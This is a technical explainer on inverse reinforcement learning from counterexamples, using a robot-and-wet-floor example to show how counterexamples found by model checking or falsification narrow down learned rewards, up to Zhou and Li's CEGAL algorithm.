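# Inverse reinforcement learning from counterexamples: learning a reward that separates unsafe from safe trajectories

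## Rewards, demonstrations and why safe examples are not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, usually an expert's. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

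People infer rewards from demonstrations because rewards are often hard to write down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) contrast chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, with a job like cleaning a table, which has no obvious formula. The largest real-world application they know of is at Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

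Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from counterexamples adds evidence of failures to demonstrations, which mostly show things going right. A counterexample is a trajectory, or a set of trajectories, showing that an agent's behaviour breaks a stated safety rule. A search procedure finds counterexamples, usually in simulation, and the learning algorithm then looks for a reward that scores the safe trajectories higher than the unsafe ones.

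### The basic definitions

The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a starting state s₀, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s.

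An agent that follows a policy passes through a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, with one factor from the policy and one from the environment:

P(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the rewards along it, G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ). An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

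An unrestricted reward function has one free number for every state, which is far too many to learn from a handful of demonstrations. A common simplification, which Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, also adopt, is to describe each state by a short list of features f(s) and to make the reward a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w · f(s)

The designer picks the features, and the algorithm learns the weights w. Doubling every weight doubles every return but does not change how policies rank, so methods usually cap the length of w at 1.

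The linear form has a convenient consequence. Define the feature expectations of a policy as the expected discounted total of each feature,

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ) | π ].

The weights do not depend on time, so they come out of the sum, and the expected return of the policy is w · μ(π). With a linear reward, the expected return therefore depends on the policy only through the vector μ(π). The learner rarely has access to the expert's policy, but it can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrated trajectories.

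### The problem and its degenerate answer

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write down the rewards directly. Russell also argued that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy, because a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward behind it still applies.

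Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked the problem out for Markov decision processes (MDPs). The learner has the MDP without its reward, along with behaviour that it assumes to be optimal, and must infer the reward. The paper first treats the case in which the learner knows the expert's entire policy, and then the more realistic case in which it has only a finite set of trajectories.

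Finding a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal is an ill-posed problem, meaning that it does not have a single answer. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has an expected return of zero, so the expert's policy is optimal along with all the rest. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that "R=0 is always a solution". Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and characterised the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. As a rule of thumb for choosing from that set, they proposed taking the reward that sets the observed policy as far apart as possible from the alternatives.

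Even after the zero reward is excluded, different rewards can still explain the same demonstrations. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a cell x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another cell, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on one of the shortest paths to x. Both rewards produce the same behaviour in that maze. Amin and Singh propose moving the walls and observing the agent again. In a maze where x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding. This works well if the expert is available for repeated experiments, but it isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

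### A robot and a wet floor

A smaller example shows what the ambiguity means for safety. A robot must get from a start to a goal. It can take a short route over a wet floor, where it may slip, or a longer detour on dry ground. It can also take a mixed route, which starts on the detour, then moves onto the wet floor and continues to the goal. The safety rule forbids entering the wet floor.

Three features describe the states: wet floor, detour and goal. Each is 1 when the robot is in that place and 0 otherwise. Every run ends at the goal, so no discounting is needed (γ = 1), and a route's feature totals are counts. The short route has counts (1, 0, 1), the detour (0, 1, 1) and the mixed route (1, 1, 1). A policy that takes the detour nine times in ten and the short route otherwise has feature expectations (0.1, 0.9, 1).

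Suppose an expert demonstrates only the detour, a hundred times. Here are three reward functions a learner might infer, and the return each gives to the three routes.

| Route | Counts (wet floor, detour, goal) | "Wet floor is bad": w = (−1, 0, 1) | "Detour is good": w = (0, 1, 1) | "Only the goal matters": w = (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
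| Mixed | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The detour has the highest return in every column, alone or tied, so all three rewards are consistent with an expert who behaves optimally. In the first column, the expert avoids the water. In the second, the expert likes the detour and doesn't care about the water. In the third, the choice is arbitrary. Repeating the demonstration doesn't help distinguish these rewards, because each repeat has the same counts.

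More generally, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights on wet floor, detour and goal. The detour does at least as well as the short route when w₂ ≥ w₁, and at least as well as the mixed route when w₁ ≤ 0. Any weights that meet both conditions fit the demonstrations, including all-zero weights.

Without discounting, an expert's strict preference for the detour over the mixed route would force w₁ below zero. With γ = 0.9, however, the delay alone makes the mixed route worse, because it reaches the goal one step later than the detour. The detour then stays strictly best as long as w₁ is below both w₂ and a tenth of w₃. A reward function that gives the robot a small positive reward for standing on the wet floor is therefore compatible with an expert who strictly prefers to stay dry.

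If the robot ends up on the detour anyway, the difference between the two rewards perhaps matters little in the building where the expert gave the demonstrations, though the ties in the table are already a worry. But a learned reward is supposed to carry over to new circumstances. Suppose the robot is in another building with no detour and two equally long corridors to the goal, one of them freshly mopped. The robot takes the dry corridor under the first reward, but the second scores both corridors the same. Gleave and Toyer point out that many of the differences between rewards that fit the same demonstrations change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. Those unvisited states tend to be the ones that matter for safety.

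### Why demonstrations leave failure out

Experts seldom demonstrate failures, though doing so would be an obvious remedy. The main reason, as Zhou and Li observe, is that failing may do irreversible damage, such as crashing a vehicle. They argue that without negative examples, the estimated reward can be badly biased, and an agent may learn an unsafe policy even when every demonstration was safe. Their grid-world experiment, with 10,000 safe demonstrations, supports this.

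Recent robotics papers describe the same problem. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes expert data as mostly successful runs with little coverage of unsafe behaviour, and links this to a higher risk of collision once the robot leaves the states that the expert covered. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), on robots that handle objects, argues that a reward learned from successes alone cannot reliably score failures or half-finished attempts. It discusses one workaround, a system called ReWiND, which plays videos of successful runs backwards, so that a robot putting a cup down appears to undo its work. This takes little effort and gives the learner examples of progress going down. But a reversed video contains only the states that the successful run went through, so it can't show the robot near a wet floor if the original run never went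 there.

Experts are also not always safe enough. Zhou and Li point out that the expert's policy may reach unsafe states too often, and that engineers may set or tighten the risk limit after learning ends. In either case, more demonstrations from the same expert will not help.

Searching for trajectories on which a policy breaks a safety rule requires a specification, which is a formal statement of the rule, and a model or simulator of the environment. It does not require anyone to crash a real vehicle. The engineer who writes the specification needs to know only that the robot must keep off a wet floor, or must keep off it in at least 95 runs out of 100, and not how bad the wet floor is compared with a late arrival.

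Even when the rule is already available in this form, learning a reward is useful, mostly because the rule covers safety but not the task. A robot that is switched off never enters the wet floor, but it also does no work. Zhou and Li therefore look for a policy that satisfies the specification while performing as close to the expert as possible, and they use demonstrations to learn what the expert does. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* draws a similar distinction between successful runs, which show which actions lead to the goal, and failures, which mainly mark out regions to avoid and give little information about what to do instead.

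### The loop

The search is most useful when it is aimed at what the current reward actually produces. This leads to a loop:

1. Learn a reward from the safe demonstrations and whatever counterexamples are available so far.
2. Train a policy that does well under that reward.
3. Search for trajectories on which this policy violates the specification.
4. If the search finds any, add them to the unsafe examples and return to the first step. Otherwise stop.

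Most IRL algorithms already alternate between the first two steps, updating the reward and then the policy until neither changes (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). Zhou and Li added a verifier, which checks whether a policy violates the specification. They modelled their method on counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which one program generates candidate solutions and another searches for counterexamples, each of which narrows the choice of the next candidate.

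The robot can go through the loop by hand. Start with the demonstrations of the detour and suppose the learner settles on w = (0, 1, 1), which fits them. Under this reward the detour and the mixed route tie at 2, so training may well produce a policy that takes the mixed route. The search then returns the trajectory from the start to the detour, onto the wet floor and on to the goal. The learner must now find weights under which the demonstrated detour beats this trajectory:

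w₂ + w₃ > w₁ + w₂ + w₃

which simplifies to w₁ < 0. A single counterexample has settled what a hundred demonstrations could not, that the wet floor itself is bad. The all-zero reward is out as well, because zero is not greater than zero.

The new condition does not rule out every unsafe policy. The weights (−1, −1, 1) satisfy it and fit the demonstrations, but they penalise the detour as heavily as the water, so the short route and the detour both have a return of 0. If training produces a policy that takes the short route, the search returns that route as another counterexample, and the learner adds the condition w₂ > w₁. Under both conditions, the detour has a strictly higher return than either alternative, so every optimal policy keeps the robot dry.

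The loop may fail to find a policy that is both safe enough and close enough to the expert because, as Zhou and Li note, one may not exist. A real robot also has far more than three routes, so no loop could rule out the unsafe ones one at a time. The method relies mainly on the features to rule them out. Once w₁ is negative, every trajectory that touches the wet floor loses return for doing so, including those the search never found.

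## What a counterexample is and how a search finds one

In the robot's first round of learning, the search returned a single rule-breaking trajectory, in which the robot took the detour and then went onto the wet floor. Researchers also use the word "counterexample" for sets of trajectories, regions of states, and states that a learned reward gets wrong. A learner that treats all these kinds of counterexample alike can end up with the wrong reward.

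### Four meanings of the word

A single trajectory is enough to show that a system breaks a rule when the rule forbids something outright. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes safety properties, under which some bad event never happens, from liveness properties, under which some good event eventually does. One recorded run can refute "the robot never enters the wet floor", but unless the rule sets a deadline, no finite run can refute "the robot eventually reaches the goal", because the robot might still get there.

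Many rules tolerate some risk, so a single bad run may not prove that a policy violates them. Suppose a robot may enter the wet floor with probability at most p* = 0.05. Under its policy, it turns straight onto the wet floor with probability 0.04. Otherwise it takes the detour, and from there it strays onto the wet floor with probability 0.025, so this second route has probability 0.96 × 0.025 = 0.024. Neither route's probability exceeds 0.05, but their sum, 0.064, does, so the counterexample consists of both routes.

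Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the general definition, which Zhou and Li also use. Take the paths that begin in the starting state and end as soon as they reach an unsafe state. A counterexample is any set C of these paths for which

Σ P(τ) > p*, summed over the paths τ in C.

Every path ends at its first unsafe state, so no path is the beginning of another, and the probability of a set of paths is the sum of their individual probabilities. A counterexample is minimal if no other counterexample has fewer paths.

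A verifier may also return a whole region of states from which the policy will break the rule. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) call a violation from such a region "inevitable" in *VESPA*, a method for repairing decision-tree policies, though a different policy might well avoid it. Suppose the robot's policy always turns from the detour onto the wet floor. The detour then belongs to the failing region, although it is dry and the robot could go straight on to the goal. A learner that marked the whole region as unsafe would penalise the detour along with the water, as the weights (−1, −1, 1) did.

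A counterexample to a policy can be a trajectory, a set or a region. A learned reward can also have counterexamples, which are unsafe states that it scores high. If the learned reward gives the wet floor +0.05, the wet floor is a counterexample, even if no policy has gone there yet. The ReQueST method generates such states for people to rate.

### What a counterexample rules out

The loop of learning, training and searching comes from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a way of writing programs automatically. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement* (Baheri, 2023) credits CEGIS to Solar-Lezama and colleagues in 2006. *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training of Neural Networks* (Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) explains that each counterexample eliminates the current candidate program and every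 other candidate that fails in the same way. CEGIS therefore never proposes the same program twice.

In Zhou and Li's version, when a policy passes the check, the learner adds it to a set of safe candidates and keeps searching for one that is closer to the expert.

In reward learning, the candidate is a reward but the search tests a policy, so a failure does not always eliminate the candidate. It does if the environment is deterministic and the policy is optimal under the current reward, because the failing trajectory then has at least as high a return as any demonstration from the same start. Requiring the demonstration to score strictly higher than the failing trajectory therefore rules out the current reward. This requirement ruled out w = (0, 1, 1), which gave the detour and the mixed route the same return of 2.

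Now suppose the robot slid onto the wet floor by bad luck, or that training stopped too early. The current reward may already score the failing trajectory below the demonstrations. The new condition then rules nothing out, so the learner can return the same reward in the next round. More training or a heavier penalty may help, but adding the same trajectory again will not.

### Probabilistic model checking

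If the engineer has a complete model of the environment with a finite number of states, a model checker can calculate the risk exactly. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has only states and transition probabilities. The checker computes the total probability of reaching an unsafe state and compares it with p*. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) reports that tools such as PRISM do this quickly even for models with millions of states. Finding the counterexample takes a separate computation afterwards.

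That computation becomes a shortest-path problem when each transition with probability P is given the length −ln P. The lengths along a path add up to the negative log of the path's probability, so the shortest path to an unsafe state is also the most probable one. For the robot, the path to the wet floor has length −ln 0.04 ≈ 3.22 on the short route and −ln 0.96 − ln 0.025 ≈ 3.73 on the mixed route.

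A k-shortest-paths algorithm lists the paths in order of length, and the checker adds each path's probability to a running total. The total is 0.04 after the short route and 0.064 after the mixed route, which exceeds 0.05, so the checker stops. The set is minimal because each step adds the most likely remaining path. If the rule has a time limit, such as the 64 steps in Zhou and Li's grid world, the algorithm also caps the number of transitions.

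Such lists can become very long. Han and colleagues studied a protocol by which computers in a ring elect a leader, and found that the number of paths can grow doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters. Ábrahám and colleagues describe a more compact alternative, the critical subsystem. This is a fragment of the model in which the probability of reaching an unsafe state already exceeds p*, and it represents all the failing paths inside it. Finding the smallest such fragment is NP-complete when the model includes choices between actions, so the search can become very slow as models grow.

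### Minimising a robustness score

A falsifier needs only a simulator, in which it searches for disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the moves of other drivers, that make the policy fail. Purely random search can take too long when failures are rare, so most falsifiers score how close each run came to failing. For rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, the usual score is robustness, which is positive when the run satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it.

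Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres away from the wet floor. The robustness of a run is the smallest distance to the wet floor at any time, minus the required distance:

ρ(τ) = minₜ d(sₜ) − 0.5

Without disturbances, the robot passes at a distance of 0.8 metres, so ρ = 0.3. A sideways push of 0.2 metres reduces the distance to 0.6 metres, so ρ = 0.1. A yes-or-no check would call both runs safe, but the drop in ρ shows that a harder push is worth trying. A push of 0.4 metres reduces the distance to 0.4 metres, so ρ = −0.1 and the falsifier has found a counterexample.

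Corso and colleagues list many optimisers for finding counterexamples, including simulated annealing, evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisation. All of them must search a space of disturbance sequences that grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the vehicle's equations are known, gradients help. Clavière and colleagues take a safe run, find the point where it comes closest to the boundary of the safe set, and calculate how to change the starting state so that this point moves outwards.

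The score also doesn't always show how close a run came to failure. One rule that Corso and colleagues discuss forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The robustness at any moment is the larger of the amounts by which the two separations exceed their limits. For aircraft 800 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically, these amounts are 300 and −10, so the robustness is 300, which doesn't show that the vertical separation is already below its limit.

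Baheri connects falsification to IRL. Bayesian optimisation searches for the environment settings with the lowest robustness, and if the run in those settings fails, an IRL step uses the trajectory to update the policy. However, Baheri's convergence theorem assumes that each round makes the policy at least as robust as before, which is most of what needs proving. The printed update rule also minimises expected reward, although unsafe trajectories are the ones with low reward, so the sign is probably wrong.

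### Adaptive stress testing

The worst failure is often a very unlikely one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, causing a collision we could not avoid. Failures like this are almost always possible, so their method looks for the most likely failure instead.

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent, an adversary, to choose the disturbances. The adversary receives:

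- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing
- ln p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s.

The adversary's reward is separate from the one that IRL tries to infer. The logarithms of the step probabilities add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so if the failure bonus is large enough, the adversary maximizes its reward by causing the most probable failure.

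Suppose there are three ways to push the robot too close to the wet floor. A single push of 0.4 metres has probability 0.001, two pushes of 0.2 metres have probability 0.05 each, and a single push of 0.8 metres has probability one in a million. Their log-probabilities are about −6.9, −6.0 and −13.8, ignoring the steps without a push. Adaptive stress testing returns the two small pushes. A falsifier that minimises robustness returns the push of 0.8 metres, which takes the robot to the edge of the water and gives ρ = −0.5.

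Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely scenarios for near mid-air collisions. The prototype software did not expose its internal state, so the adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Rerunning the simulator with the same sequence of seeds could replay any failure.

### Trajectories from a learned model

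For cases where the engineer has neither a model nor a simulator, Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, build a model from the agent's experience. The agent explores the real environment and discovers hazards only by running into them. Once a statistical test indicates that the agent is breaking the safety requirement too often, exploration pauses and the search for a counterexample begins.

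1. The program divides the explored states into boxes and labels each box safe or unsafe. Every unsafe state that the agent has visited must fall in an unsafe box, while a small share of safe states may end up there too.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities between boxes from the recorded runs.
3. A solver finds a critical subsystem of this small model, preferring actions that the agent currently values highly and is therefore likely to take.
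4. The program simulates runs inside the subsystem. For each move from one box to the next, it draws a real transition between those boxes from the records.

Each step of such a trajectory was recorded, but the full sequence may never have occurred. One recorded transition may end in one corner of a box while the next begins in a different corner, so a synthesised trajectory could contain a failure that is impossible in the real environment. Larger boxes increase this risk.

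### Which failures the search returns

None of these searches is designed to return a fair sample of failures. Path listing and adaptive stress testing look for the most likely failures, and falsifiers look for the worst. Model checkers for rules without probabilities often return the shortest one because they explore short paths first. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that falsification tends to converge on a single failure without exploring the others.

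If the search returns only the robot's likeliest failure, the short route, the learner gets just one condition on the reward weights, w₂ > w₁. The weights (0, 1, 1) satisfy it but give the detour and the mixed route the same reward. The loop can correct this bias if a later round finds the mixed route, but that requires the search to keep finding new kinds of failure.

Averaging can weaken the evidence too. The short route makes up 62.5 percent of the robot's failures and the mixed route 37.5 percent. Averaging their counts gives the learner the vector (1, 0.375, 1), and the detour then does better if w₁ < 0.625 w₂. The weights (0, 1, 1) also pass this test, although the mixed route alone would have ruled them out.

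Where a trajectory ends also matters. Under Han and colleagues' definition, a failing path stops when the robot first enters the wet floor, before it reaches the goal. The short and mixed routes then have feature counts of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The detour scores higher than both under the reward (0, 0, 1), which gives value only to reaching the goal, because only the detour gets there. In this example, the learner has to let failing runs continue to the goal before it counts their features. Otherwise it can separate safe from unsafe trajectories without learning anything about water.

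Some methods produce a more representative set. Ji and Filieri forbid the solver from reusing some of its earlier choices, so it must find different counterexamples. Importance sampling draws runs from a distribution that makes failures common and gives each run the weight p/q, where p is the run's true probability and q is its probability under that distribution. Suppose the search draws the short route half the time and the mixed route a quarter of the time. Their weights are 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 and 0.024/0.25 = 0.096. If safe runs count as zero, the average weight over many draws approaches the true failure probability of 0.064. The weights also restore the true proportions of the two routes.

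### What it means to find nothing

A model checker that covers every possibility and finds no violation has proved the policy safe up to the time limit in the rule, as long as the model is accurate. A falsifier runs only a limited number of trials, so it can't prove safety by finding no violation. The loop of Clavière and colleagues, for example, ends in success when the falsifier finds no counterexample in a fixed number of trials.

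Random sampling supports a statistical claim about how often a policy fails. If the policy fails in a fraction p₀ of runs, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p₀)ᴺ. This chance falls below 5 percent after 59 runs for p₀ = 0.05, and after 2,995 for p₀ = 0.001. The runs must be independent draws from normal operating conditions, so an optimiser's unsuccessful attempts to find a failure do not count.

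Some failures are rarer still. König and colleagues examined six policies for CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All six had near-perfect average returns, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of a thousand random episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding one of these failures.

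Exhaustive methods can instead report failures that cannot happen. To keep the calculation manageable, the VESPA verifier encloses the states that the policy can reach in shapes that are slightly too large. The extra states can cause false alarms, though a verdict of "safe" is still a proof. False alarms were rare in MountainCarContinuous, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Of the starting regions that were not proved safe, 98.6 percent contained a real failing episode. A false alarm would still label a safe trajectory as unsafe in the data, so it makes sense to replay each counterexample in the simulator before learning a reward from it.

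### Using counterexamples without learning a reward

Counterexamples can also improve a policy directly. Clavière and colleagues run a slower but more reliable controller in the states where their neural network failed, and add its outputs to the network's training data. This worked in 44 of 50 vehicle-control problems. They deliberately avoid rewards because infinite bonuses for obeying the rule and infinite penalties for breaking it often lead to very poor performance. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, keep penalties but make them proportional to the size of the violation, which they measure with a verifier.

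VESPA changes where training episodes begin, without changing the reward. When the verifier finds a violation, VESPA traces it back through the preceding steps (ten for CartPole), because no action can save a pole that has already fallen. Half of the new training episodes then start in the resulting region. König and colleagues compared this with a control that used the same loop of training and verification but started episodes from ordinary states.

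On CartPole, the verifier could initially prove the policies safe for an average of 63.8 of 200 steps. VESPA raised this average to at least 85.1 after two rounds, while the control took ten rounds to reach that level. The final averages were at least 92.7 for VESPA and at least 85.2 for the control. The verifier did not prove any policy safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory, which happened in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs. VESPA's average return also fell from 496 to 423, compared with 477 for the control.

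On MountainCarContinuous, "safe" means the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps. None of the 12 initial policies passed. VESPA produced a provably safe policy in 53 of 60 runs, and the control did so in 46 of 60. Most of the improvement therefore came from further training and repeated checks, with a smaller gain from the counterexamples.

Ji and Filieri use their synthesised trajectories for offline practice. The agent replays them, receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state, and so comes to value the actions that led there less. It then returns to the real environment, where every action is still available. They tested this in four navigation tasks, averaging over ten runs:

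| Task | Safety rate, standard learner | Safety rate, with counterexamples | Reward, standard learner | Reward, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 29.9% | 57.2% | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 33.9% | 44.3% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| HybridGrid | 54.8% | 68.7% | 0.753 | 0.78 |
| MarsRover | 68.1% | 77.5% | 0.947 | 0.86 |

Safety violations fell by about 29 percent on average, which is a substantial improvement. The paper's abstract reports a 40.3 percent reduction, but that number is the average relative increase in the safety rate. Finding a counterexample took only 0.1 to 4 seconds on average on a laptop.

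Both methods need a task reward from the start, and neither produces one that could be reused in another building or on another robot. This is not a drawback on CartPole, where the standard reward already fully covers the safety rule and the failures come from imperfect training, but it is a problem when the reward itself favours unsafe behaviour. Ji and Filieri prove that their agent converges to a safe policy with the highest possible reward, if one exists. If every highest-reward policy is unsafe, the offline penalties push the agent away from the unsafe behaviour and the real environment's reward draws it back. Ji and Filieri suggest that the designer then either relax the safety requirement or put reward first, but the designer could also change the reward.

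## Separating safe from unsafe with the largest margin

Zhou and Li built counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL), an algorithm that changes the reward whenever a policy fails their verifier's check. It computes new reward weights that balance imitating the expert against scoring safe policies above the counterexamples, then trains a new policy with those weights. The mathematics comes from an older algorithm that imitates an expert without using counterexamples.

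### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a policy that does about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, without knowing that reward. If the reward is linear, it is enough to match the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. Suppose a policy π comes within a distance ε of them. For any weights of length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

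|w · μ_E − w · μ(π)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε

The policy's expected return is therefore within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are.

To find such a policy, the algorithm keeps a list of policies π₀, π₁, …, which starts with an arbitrary one, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t:

   t = max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of [ minⱼ w · (μ_E − μ(πⱼ)) ]

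2. If t ≤ ε, stop.
3. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to the first step.

In geometric terms, each policy in this optimisation is a point in feature space whose coordinates are its feature expectations. An agent can mix policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run, and the mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of the originals. The points for all mixtures of the listed policies form a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every listed policy's point.

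For a fixed w, the expert's smallest lead over the policies on the list is also its smallest lead over all their mixtures, because w · μ is linear. For a fixed mixture μ, the best w of length 1 points from μ to μ_E and gives a lead of ‖μ_E − μ‖. By the minimax theorem, the maximum over w and the minimum over μ can be taken in either order, so the margin t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest point of the hull, and the best w points from that point to μ_E. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, solves the same problem with the expert on one side and the earlier policies on the other.

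When t falls to ε, some mixture of the policies on the list is within ε of the expert. Abbeel and Ng prove that this happens after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The learned weights may still differ from the expert's true weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward function" as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far, which seems right to me as a description of the geometry.

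Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a highway driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator put avoiding collisions first and never hit a car, and the learned weight on collisions was −0.077. In the "nasty" style, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the weight was +0.234. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in the nasty demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy, so the learned policy was slightly more dangerous than the demonstration.

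The nice driver's weight is negative even though that demonstration contained no collisions. The weights point from the earlier policies towards the expert, so the earlier policies must have collided more often than the expert did. These failed imitations therefore already serve as negative examples of a sort. But the algorithm treats every departure from the expert alike, whether the policy hits a car or just drives in a different lane, and it stops once the remaining difference is below ε.

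### The robot with one and two counterexamples

Counterexamples can take the place of the earlier policies in this calculation. The robot's expert takes the detour, with counts (0, 1, 1), and suppose the only counterexample is the short route, with counts (1, 0, 1). The difference between them is (−1, 1, 0), so the weights with the largest margin are

w = (−1, 1, 0)/√2 ≈ (−0.71, 0.71, 0)

and the margin is √2 ≈ 1.41. These weights penalise the wet floor and reward the detour equally. The two routes differ in both respects, and a single comparison gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

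Under these weights, the detour returns 0.71, the mixed route 0 and the short route −0.71, so the robot stays dry in this building. Another building might have a dry route with one stretch of detour and a longer route with three stretches of detour and one puddle. The dry route returns 0.71 and the longer one (3 − 1) × 0.71 ≈ 1.41, so the robot walks through the puddle.

Now add the mixed route, with counts (1, 1, 1). The old weights put the detour ahead of it by only 0.71. The hull of the two counterexamples is the line segment between them, and its nearest point to the detour is the mixed route itself. The new weights are

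w = (−1, 0, 0)

with a margin of 1 over both counterexamples. They isolate the hazard, and the robot in the other building now takes the dry route.

But the loop would not have found this second counterexample by itself. The first set of weights already makes the detour the best route, so the policy passes the check and the search ends. The new weights also fail to reward reaching the goal. Every route in the data reaches it, so the goal cancels out of every comparison and gets a weight of zero. A robot that never leaves the start has a return of 0, the same as one that takes the detour.

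### Balancing imitation against safety

CEGAL therefore combines separation with imitation. It keeps a list Π of policies that have passed the safety check and a list CEX of counterexamples, and it defines two margins for any weights w:

- imitation margin: I(w) = min over π in Π of w · (μ_E − μ(π))
- safety margin: S(w) = min over π in Π and c in CEX of w · (μ(π) − μ(c))

The imitation margin is how much higher the expert scores than the best safe policy found so far. The safety margin is positive when the lowest-scoring safe policy scores higher than the highest-scoring counterexample. If the convex hulls of the safe policies and the counterexamples do not overlap, the largest possible safety margin is the distance between them.

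The learner then solves

max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of [ k · I(w) + (1 − k) · S(w) ]

where k is between 0 and 1. At k = 1 this is Abbeel and Ng's objective, and at k = 0 only the separation from the counterexamples counts. For any fixed k it is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle in polynomial time.

When the margins are added, a large value of one can outweigh a negative value of the other. The best weights for a given k may then score a counterexample above some safe policies, or a safe but useless policy above the expert.

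### The algorithm step by step

CEGAL needs an MDP without its reward, the features, the expert's feature expectations, the specification and the tolerance ε. It also needs a safe initial policy π₀. π₀ can be the policy with the lowest risk, which the tool PRISM-games can compute, or something as simple as staying in the starting cell.

If π₀ is already within ε of the expert, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise π₀ becomes the first entry in Π. The algorithm sets k to 1 and a lower bound on k, called inf, to 0, and obtains a first candidate by plain apprenticeship learning. It then repeats these steps:

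1. The verifier, a probabilistic model checker, compares the candidate's risk with the limit p*.
2. If the risk is too high, the counterexample generator finds a minimal counterexample and adds it to CEX.
3. If the candidate passed and is within ε of the expert, the algorithm returns it and stops. If it passed but is further away, it joins Π, inf rises to the current k, and k goes back to 1.
4. If the candidate failed and k is within a small tolerance σ of inf, the algorithm gives up and returns the policy in Π that is closest to the expert. Otherwise k moves towards inf: k ← α · inf + (1 − α) · k, where the step length α is between 0 and 1.
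5. The learner solves the objective for the new k and computes the optimal policy for the resulting weights, which becomes the next candidate.

The algorithm shifts the balance towards safety after each failure and tries full imitation again after each success. The lower bound inf keeps k from falling below a value that has already produced a safe policy.

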